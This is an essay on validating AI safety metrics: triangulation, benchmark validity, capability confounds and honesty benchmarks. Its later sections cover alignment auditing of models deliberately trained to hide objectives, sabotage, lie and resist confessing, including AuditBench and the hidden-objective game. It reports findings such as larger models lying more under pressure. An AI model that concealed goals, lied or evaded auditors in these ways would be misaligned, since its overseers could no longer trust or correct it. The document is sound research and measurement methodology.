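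Repeating a study with the same materials gave much more consistent results. Effects in the two rounds correlated at 0.92, and all five original findings held up with their original materials. But when Landy and colleagues combined the results across designs, they found support for only two of the five hypotheses, those about extreme offers and needless work. A researcher who had only rerun the other three original studies would have become more confident in claims that most other designs didn't support.

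For example, the original questionnaire on prejudice asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", with the reassurance that they need not endorse those feelings. Most people agreed. Other teams asked in other ways and overall found no such tendency. Landy and colleagues suspect that the qualifiers had made it too easy to agree.

Incompetent teams don't seem to explain why the effects varied. Which team designed a study accounted for practically none of the variation, and leaving out the 18 sets of materials that independent scientists rated least informative made little difference. But 141 researchers could partly predict the results from the materials alone. Their average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the effects, and they had some success even at predicting which designs for the same question would show larger effects. An alignment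 team could run a similar check with little effort by asking colleagues to predict its result from the prompts and scoring rule.

Five questions, mostly about moral judgement, are a small sample, and they weren't chosen to represent psychology, let alone AI research. The variation might be larger elsewhere, since Landy and colleagues recruited the teams through their own networks and limited them to short online studies. The closest parallel in alignment is a comparative claim, such as that a training method makes a model less deceptive. If the claim rests on one test, rerunning it can show that the result is stable on that test, but a differently designed test might show no effect or the opposite one. Two of the five hypotheses did hold up, so a single operationalization can still be useful, but a team can't tell from its own results whether it chose a good one.

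### Five scores for deception in conversation

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures of deception on the same conversations. One language model had some facts and a goal, and another played a trusting listener. In the four settings, a seller wanted a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker sought a donation, and two agents bargained over items. Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each setting, on a scale from 1 to 5.

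| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's statements that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of how deceptive each statement is | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements that the judge calls false | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change | 0.738 |
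| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |

All five scores overlap a fair amount with what people call deception, but which setting appears most deceptive depends on the score. Of the four settings, the charity conversations had the lowest falsehood count (0.167) and the highest belief misalignment (0.512), while bargaining had the highest falsehood count (0.398) and the lowest belief misalignment (0.362). The scores varied widely within each setting, so the exact order is uncertain, but the reversal makes sense because a speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false, and a listener may hear a falsehood without believing it.

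The human ratings are valuable because language models produced all five automatic scores, either as judges or by reporting what the listener believed, so those scores share a source of error. People make mistakes too, but probably not all the same ones. A high correlation with human ratings is not enough to show that a measure is valid. Deceptive regret had the second-highest correlation, although it counts any change of belief, including a change towards the truth, so an honest seller who corrects a buyer's mistake gets a high score. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.738 and 0.788 is weak evidence that one measure is better.

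Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a training signal in the house-selling task. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the developer's instruction-tuned version, a reduction of 77.6%. But the training was designed to improve this score. Human ratings of the new model's conversations would be better evidence of greater honesty, because the model was not trained to please those raters.

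### What models report and what they do

Researchers can measure a model's character by asking it about itself, which takes little effort, or by observing what it does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did both with 12 instruction-tuned language models in *The Personality Illusion*. They used standard questionnaires to measure six traits, including agreeableness and self-regulation. Then they adapted tasks from psychology to measure risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. In the risk task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma and then faced the same dilemma with a user who disagreed.

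Research on people links these traits to these behaviours, so Han and colleagues could predict the direction of each relationship. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The only model that did clearly better than chance was Qwen3-235B, with 82% of its links in the predicted direction.

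The researchers also told models to adopt a personality. Telling them to be agreeable greatly increased self-reported agreeableness, but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy across three wordings of the instruction. Telling them to show self-control changed their questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

Instruction tuning made most of the self-reported traits more stable across repeated runs and more coherent with one another, much as they are in people. But the self-reports did not become a useful guide to behaviour, and a team that only repeated the questionnaires would have had no reason to suspect this.

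The gap may be smaller in newer systems. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the exception was one of the largest models in the study. The questionnaires may not be at fault either, because the test assumes that a trait such as agreeableness leads to the same behaviour in a model as in a person.

### Whether agreement confirms anything

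Agreement between tests is stronger evidence for a conclusion when the tests would be less likely to agree on it if it were false. Suppose 10% of models have some hidden fault, and a test flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. A flagged model has about a 31% chance of being faulty. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, a model flagged by both has a 64% chance of being faulty. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at about 31%.

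Some philosophers doubt that researchers are often entitled to the higher figure. As Heesen and colleagues report, Robert Hudson argues that several famous cases of triangulation in science were not triangulation, and that the probabilistic arguments for it rely on independence to show that the methods are reliable. Jacob Stegenga objects that different methods often disagree, and that defenders of triangulation pick historical cases in which the methods happened to agree. Others hold that researchers should find the right method for a question and use only that.

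Heesen and colleagues answer with a model in which each method's result counts as a vote. Suppose a household's income falls into one of four brackets, and each of three methods has a 1/3 chance of picking the right bracket and a 2/9 chance of picking each wrong one. Someone who takes the most popular answer, choosing at random when there is a tie, is right 29/81 of the time, compared with 27/81 (1/3) for someone who trusts one method. The gain is small, but it grows with more methods, and with enough of them the vote is almost certain to be right.

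They then consider a case designed to be as hard as possible for triangulation, in which one method is always right and the other two guess at random among the four brackets. A researcher who knows which method is right should use it, but one who doesn't know and picks a method at random is right half the time. A vote among the three methods does better, at 9/16, because the two bad methods rarely agree on the same wrong answer.

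That advantage depends on the two bad methods giving independent answers. If they always gave the same answer, they would outvote the good one whenever they were wrong, and the vote would be right only 1/4 of the time. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlated error would cancel the benefit, but they recommend counting two methods that almost always agree as one. In alignment work, their argument supports triangulation by a team that is unsure which of its measures to trust, which describes most teams that study deception, but it doesn't apply to three metrics that share a judge.

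In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin accepts the case for triangulation but rejects the rule that researchers should follow the most popular answer when methods disagree, and draw lots after a tie, because it commits them to a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Trpin proposes withholding judgement instead, and argues that this has a higher expected value for a researcher who doesn't know which method to trust. This suits safety decisions in which a team can wait. If the lie detector does well on one kind of lie and badly on another, staff can keep reading the random sample of transcripts.

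### What to do when measures disagree

The team can start by withholding judgement, but it will also want to know why its measures conflict. The most useful step is to read the cases where they differ most. In the house-selling task, this would soon reveal honest corrections that deceptive regret had scored as large effects. The team can fix this fault or drop the measure, but as with a change of definition, its reason should not depend on which score it preferred.

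Sometimes two measures disagree even though both work, because the concept covers more than one thing. In the charity conversations, the scores for false statements and false beliefs differed because they measured different things, and an average would describe neither. The team should report the scores separately and return to its target question to see which one the decision depends on. A company worried about customers being misled needs to know about beliefs, while an auditor checking a model's factual claims may care more about false statements.

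The results on personality could fit either explanation. If a model behaved sycophantically across several unrelated tasks while its questionnaire answers suggested otherwise, the questionnaire would probably be at fault. If its behaviour was also inconsistent across those tasks, there might be no general trait to measure. Distinguishing these cases requires a study of the correlations among a set of measures, including measures of things that should be different.

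Two measures can also both be accurate, but in different circumstances. When a model is honest under neutral conditions but deceptive under an inducement, as in *DecepEval*, researchers need a separate honesty score for each condition.

A team with five scores can usually find one that has gone up, and may be tempted to report only that one. Landy and colleagues guarded against this by committing in advance to publish the results from every design. The lie-detector team could likewise list its measures beforehand, report all of them, and decide that random transcript checks will continue unless the detector passes on each kind of lie. It could also leave one measure out of the weekly selection of detector variants, so that at least one score has not been under the same selection pressure as the 0.95 score.

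Using several methods takes time, and some critics of triangulation argue that researchers who do so will apply each one less carefully. A team with a limited budget should therefore add one good measure with a different source of error before adding more versions of the test it already has.

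## Checking that a metric agrees with the right measures and differs from the wrong ones

Two measures of deception can agree because both respond to deception, or because both respond to something else, such as factual mistakes or how capable a model is. A team can tell these explanations apart only if it also measures the things its metric should not respond to. It then checks that the metric agrees with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and agrees less with measures of different concepts (discriminant validity).

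### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a procedure for checking both agreement and difference between measures. Researchers choose at least two concepts, which Campbell and Fiske called traits, and at least two methods. They measure every concept with every method and put the correlations between all the scores in one table. A method is anything two tests can share apart from their concept, such as a questionnaire format or a rater in psychology, or a set of prompts, an answer format or a judge model in AI research.

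Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Scores for the same concept from different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither concept nor method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different concepts that share a method.
4. The concepts should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use, which takes at least three concepts to check.

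The third criterion is demanding, and many of the published psychological matrices that Campbell and Fiske examined failed it. Failure indicates a method effect, meaning agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring procedure rather than a shared concept.

Suppose the lie-detector team now wants to rank 40 models by how deceptive they are. A judge model reads dialogues and rates each model's deceptiveness, and the team's probe estimates the same thing from the model's internal activations. The team also measures factual error in both ways, using the same judge and a similar probe trained on right and wrong answers. These are the invented correlations across the 40 models, with each score's correlation with a rerun of itself on the diagonal:

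| | Deception, judged | Error, judged | Deception, probe | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, judged | 0.80 | | | |
| Error, judged | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Deception, probe | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Error, probe | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two deception scores have a modest correlation of 0.30, which is enough to meet the first criterion. It also meets the second, because it is higher than the 0.10 correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method. But judged deception correlates at 0.60 with judged error, twice as strongly as with the other measure of deception, so the matrix fails the third criterion.

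Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, a conceptual proposal for using such matrices on language models, split an observed score into a trait part, a method part and random error. The invented numbers follow from a split of this kind. In every score, the concept accounts for 30% of the variance, the method for 50% and chance for 20%. The two concepts correlate at 1/3, and everything else is independent. The correlation between two scores is then the sum of what they share:

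- Same concept, different methods: 0.30
- Different concepts, same method: 0.50 + (1/3 × 0.30) = 0.60
- Different concepts, different methods: 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.10
- Same concept, same method: 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80

Without the probes, the team could have explained the 0.60 by supposing that models that make more mistakes also deceive more. The 0.10 makes this hard to believe, because the link between deception and error nearly disappears when the two are measured with different methods.

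The last line of the calculation shows how a shared judge can make a metric look better validated than it is. If the team wrote a second deception test and used the same judge, the two tests could correlate at 0.80, with more than half of that agreement coming from the judge. A paper might still present the correlation as strong convergent validity.

Averaging the judged and probe scores for deception would increase the concept's share of the variance. The average keeps all the concept variance, 0.30, but halves the method variance to 0.25 and the chance variance to 0.10. The concept then accounts for 46% of the total variance (0.30/0.65) and the methods for 38%.

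### What 56 benchmarks have in common

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to real benchmarks, which don't form a neat grid of concepts and methods. They ran 53 models on 56 public benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with a concept based mainly on its creators' description. The labels covered four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

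Researchers removed eight benchmarks whose rankings of models looked unreliable. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. The other four seemed to rank models by whether they followed the answer format. In one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero.

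For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they reverse it. They also used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, on the 37 benchmarks with suitable right-or-wrong answers. The version they used gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

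1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability for each model and once with a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text had correlations near or below zero. Two developers who report different bias benchmarks could therefore rank the same models quite differently. Modelling separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.032 for safety pairs and 0.012 for capability pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1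 is perfect.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label correlated with each other, but benchmarks labelled reasoning correlated about as strongly with those labelled knowledge. When summarization was excluded, the average correlation was the same whether or not two benchmarks shared a label.

Desai and colleagues then looked for method effects among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated, based on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, and free response marked by a judge model. Format had a weight of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and the rest, format had a weight of 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared.

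The 0.526 is weaker evidence than it looks. Every judge-scored benchmark in this comparison tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the judge from that of the concept. That one benchmark uses multiple choice, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests, which suggests that format affects rankings. A comparison of bias benchmarks gives better evidence because it crosses concept and method more fully. Gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than two gender scores, or two race scores, from different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72.

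Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. The BBQ result is the most practical one because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

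When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, eight of the nine main results held in both the older and newer halves, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the newer models. Replacing the default judge model on four benchmarks changed none of the nine results.

Refusal and over-refusal did turn out to be distinct. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that only look dangerous, and researchers created benchmarks for it because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal test. When both were scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was −0.42, and no other pair of concepts gained as much from being treated as separate abilities.

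A negative correlation shows that one score can't replace the other, but not that the scores measure two independent traits. The formula with a single ability can't represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions, so separate abilities were bound to help. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, interpret a similar result as a single trait. They tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the scores. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with an over-refusal benchmark. They placed all three benchmarks on one factor, refusal strictness, with over-refusal at the opposite end. Under either interpretation, averaging the two kinds of score hides the trade-off between them.

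Rivera and colleagues' results also show that benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same thing. The five benchmarks of harmful-request refusal in their suite loaded on three different factors. One of them, AdvBench, loaded with a health benchmark on a factor that the researchers named "contextual harm". Those were the only two benchmarks in the suite scored by matching strings of text, so the factor could partly be an effect of the scoring method. The researchers describe their factor names as summaries and not necessarily validated constructs.

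### General capability as a rival explanation

More capable models do better on most tests, so two safety scores can agree simply because both rise with capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made this problem widely known. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated it with safety benchmarks:

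| Benchmark | What it was meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the passage | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passage | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

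For comparison, two American school mathematics tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. The two BBQ rows also suggest that the questions with a stated answer may account for much of the overlap Desai and colleagues later found with reasoning.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of it, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Across language models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a calibration error that compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score also improves when predictions separate right answers from wrong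 ones, which is easier for better-informed models.

A high correlation with capability undermines the claim that a higher benchmark score reflects a safety improvement beyond general progress, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark measures only capability. Greater capability might itself make models safer in some respect, or developers who spend more on training might also spend more on safety. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

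Later results are more mixed. Desai and colleagues classed TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark from the start. Their benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other safety concepts, but only by 0.04 on average. Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between refusal strictness and truthfulness, so a single general ability can't explain both. Neither study adjusted its correlations for capability, which Desai and colleagues recommend for future studies.

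One adjustment is the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among equally capable models. Suppose two safety scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. If capability were all they shared, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The partial correlation takes the excess over 0.49 and rescales it by the variation that capability leaves unexplained in each score:

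(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22.

Shared capability explains most of the apparent agreement. With 30 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval around the remaining correlation of 0.22 would run from about −0.16 to 0.54, so the true value might be zero.

The partial correlation of 0.22 may still be too high because the capability score is noisy, so adjusting for it removes only part of the effect of capability. If only 80% of the score's variance reflected real capability, each safety score's correlation with true capability would be 0.7/√0.8, or about 0.78. The product of these two correlations is 0.61, slightly more than the observed correlation of 0.6, so the partial correlation would fall to about −0.03.

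Adjusting for capability can also go too far. If capable models are more honest because they understand instructions better, the adjustment removes a real cause of honesty. A partial correlation is therefore most useful for testing a claim that a method makes models safer than others of similar ability, and less useful for finding out which model is safest.

### Separating honesty from accuracy by design

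Researchers can avoid some of this statistical repair by measuring the two concepts separately, which a test that only compares replies with the truth cannot do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate them, using about 1,500 examples.

Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model under pressure to state something false. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program makes two comparisons:

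- Honesty compares the statement under pressure with the belief.
- Accuracy compares the belief with the truth.

A model that is wrong about the poverty rate but repeats its belief under pressure is honest but inaccurate. If a model knows the correct figure and gives another, it is being dishonest even though its belief is accurate.

Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that combined the two scores could have made larger models look more truthful even though they lied more under pressure.

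Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts on lying agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. These self-reports are helpful, but they come from the model being tested, which may still be playing the role that the earlier prompt gave it.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model could score well by evading every question. Examples where the model has no consistent belief can't count as lies either. Larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so they had more chances to lie, which may explain part of the −0.60. Reporting lies, evasions and honest statements separately, as Ren and colleagues also do, makes these effects easier to see.

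Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, applied the same idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user. They recorded whether a model initially answered a question correctly and whether it changed its answer when a user objected. In one test, a small Llama model changed 65% of its answers, but nearly two-thirds of the answers it changed had been wrong, and changing a wrong answer after a challenge may be sensible. A Qwen model was generally most accurate in English but also abandoned correct answers most often in English, so ignorance can't account for all its sycophancy.

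### Problems with the evidence from correlations

A traditional check of convergent validity compares a new test with an established one, which safety researchers rarely have. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that no safety protocol covering several dimensions was applied consistently across leading models. Desai and colleagues respond by comparing each benchmark with a group of benchmarks, so that no single doubtful test serves as the standard. The whole group may still be wrong, but if a benchmark fits a different group better, researchers have a good reason to read its questions, as happened with BBQ.

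Weak correlations between a metric's parts are sometimes acceptable. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing. These signs needn't correlate for the total to be useful, and Desai and colleagues accept that some safety concepts may be similar. But a team can excuse any disappointing metric by calling it a composite after seeing the results. When it defines the concept, the team should therefore decide whether the parts ought to correlate. If they needn't, it has to justify their weights and check each part separately.

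A composite score can't support a claim about one of its parts. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts. Three related tendencies to refuse explained the answers better than a single one did: one for direct requests, one for requests set in a longer context, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlated at 0.79, but the copyright tendency correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorized it. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore differ in how readily they help with dangerous requests.

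Models are also not independent data points. Developers build several models from the same data and methods, so ten models from one family provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families when they estimated uncertainty. This gives more realistic confidence intervals but doesn't make the sample more varied. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and they warn that such clusters may have exaggerated the differences they found between the two developers.

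Finally, measures may correlate well because they share the same errors, which averaging can't remove. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their creators had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on the share of replies that passed or failed. They object that researchers treat refusal rates and similar scores as measures of real-world harm. Even refusal benchmarks that agree perfectly and measure refusal well may poorly predict how much harm a model would cause. To find out how much harm it would cause, researchers need evidence beyond these benchmarks.

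### A version for a small team

Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect their data. They have released the scores and suggest that the developer of a new benchmark run it on some of the same models, which takes far less computing time.

For each model, a small team needs four scores:

- its own metric;
- a measure of the same concept in a different format;
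- a measure of a different concept in the same format as its own metric;
- a general capability score.

The metric should correlate more strongly with the first comparison measure than with the second, and some of its correlation with the first should remain after adjusting for capability. Before calculating anything, the team should add the opposite pattern to its written list of signs of failure. If the team finds a method effect, a sensible next test is to change the judge or the answer format.

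Twenty models are enough to reveal a large problem but not a subtle one. A correlation of 0.50 across 20 unrelated models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, and the interval is wider if the models are related. The team can leave out one model family at a time to see whether the result depends on a single developer's models.

Short tests reduce the cost further. Rivera and colleagues selected 25 questions for each of their three factors, and the resulting rankings correlated with those from the full set at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Randomly chosen questions did nearly as well on refusal strictness and contextual harm, but clearly worse on truthfulness, at 0.67. In a blog post of the same title, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) recommend asking whether a new benchmark distinguishes models in a way that existing ones don't. If it correlates almost perfectly with a cheaper test,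 the team can use that test instead.

Teams that publish question-level results can also check whether their metric combines several behaviours. Stewart and colleagues' analysis needed only a table of which models passed which questions, and they have released their code.

A team that works on only one model can make a similar comparison across that model's replies. The lie-detector team could label a few hundred replies for deception, factual error, obedience to the prompt and length, then check which label correlates most strongly with the detector's score. If the score tracks obedience better than deception, the team has found a serious fault without running another model. These correlations cover only how the detector sorts one model's replies, so the team would still need scores from many models before using the detector to rank models.

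## Testing a metric on cases where the answer is known

Several measures can agree and still be wrong, so a team also needs outside evidence. It can test its metric on planted cases, where it already knows the answer. It can also check whether a better score on the metric leads to better results on a downstream task, which is closer to the aim than the metric is. The proxy tasks that Google DeepMind pairs with its North Stars are downstream tasks of this kind.

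### What planted cases can show

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to conceal certain behaviours. Because they knew what each model was concealing, they could count the lies that a detector missed.

Misses are very hard to count when the problems aren't known in advance. Suppose an auditor reports five problems in a company's newest model. Staff can investigate all five and work out the auditor's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. They can't work out its coverage, the share of the model's problems that it found, because nobody has a complete list of them. As Marks (2025) points out in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, researchers who plant the problems themselves have a list.

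In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. The researchers knew it had missed three only because they had planted them. With just ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 35% to 93%, even if they were a random sample of possible flaws.

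Testing a method on models without the planted property shows how often it raises false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Three saboteurs are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a method that catches such models only 37% of the time would still catch all three about one time in 20. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to overt sabotage.

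### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

The model's goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model scores a language model's replies during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. The trainers gave the model documents describing its situation, then trained it not to reveal this goal. As Marks describes it, the model could state its goal but withheld it, and it behaved badly in ways nobody had directly trained. The bad behaviour followed from the goal, as people fear it would in a real misaligned model.

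*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. The methods in the original paper included searching the training data by meaning and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The second method works because a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it in another role.

Four teams can show that the task is possible, but they give little indication of how often auditors would succeed. The game is hard to repeat because, as Anthropic notes, auditors who know the answer can't play again, and finding enough new experts is nearly impossible.

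Anthropic therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent wrote tests for specified behaviours, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours.

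Repeatable games let researchers measure what a tool contributes by comparing an agent's success rates with and without it. Marks proposes that developers of auditing tools judge their work by this difference, a suggestion that became part of a wider dispute over whether metrics should guide alignment research at all. However, agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor.

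### Fifty-six models instead of one

A success rate on one model may depend more on that model than on the auditing method, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either with a milder method that showed them examples of good concealment or with a stronger one that also penalized confessions.

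An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model found the right answer among the ten. This score measures coverage but not precision, since a run with nine wrong guesses can still succeed. Precision would be hard to measure because the original Llama model has its own quirks, so a guess that doesn't match the planted behaviour may still be correct.

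| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Putting opening words in the target's mouth, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

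The method of planting mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and there no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper model had reached 86.6% on the easiest group, so researchers who had built only that group would have thought they had nearly solved the problem.

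In *AuditBench*, planted cases also exposed a misleading metric. While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quick check of whether a tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent. For instance, without a helper model, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. Even good evidence didn't always help. A model that cheated on programming tests showed internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

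### How far planted cases carry over

The most serious doubt about planted cases is whether they resemble natural flaws. Marks sees a huge risk that researchers will develop techniques that work only on models with planted flaws. The original test model was less coherent than a normal one because of its elaborate training. It had also seen documents that more or less stated its secret, so finding one gave an auditor most of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues note a similar problem with their own models, because narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave no such trace.

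Capable models may also hide things better. One commenter on Marks's post observed that current systems don't reliably conceal secret aims, so simply questioning them is very effective, but didn't expect this to work on the systems that cause the most concern. Another would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if the audit had found every planted problem, because a model working against its auditors could exploit whatever they overlook. A good score on planted cases is therefore much weaker evidence than a bad one. There is little reason to trust a method on models that are good at concealment if it misses flaws that are poorly hidden.

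Some commenters also questioned average success rates. One expected most methods to score near 0% or near 100% on any given model, so a rise from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a model on which every existing method fails. Marks takes gradual improvements more seriously. The results in *AuditBench* partly support the commenter. With ordinary chat alone, the agent detected concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it detected opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. An average over such different cases depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers chose to plant, so they should report the success rate for each behaviour separately.

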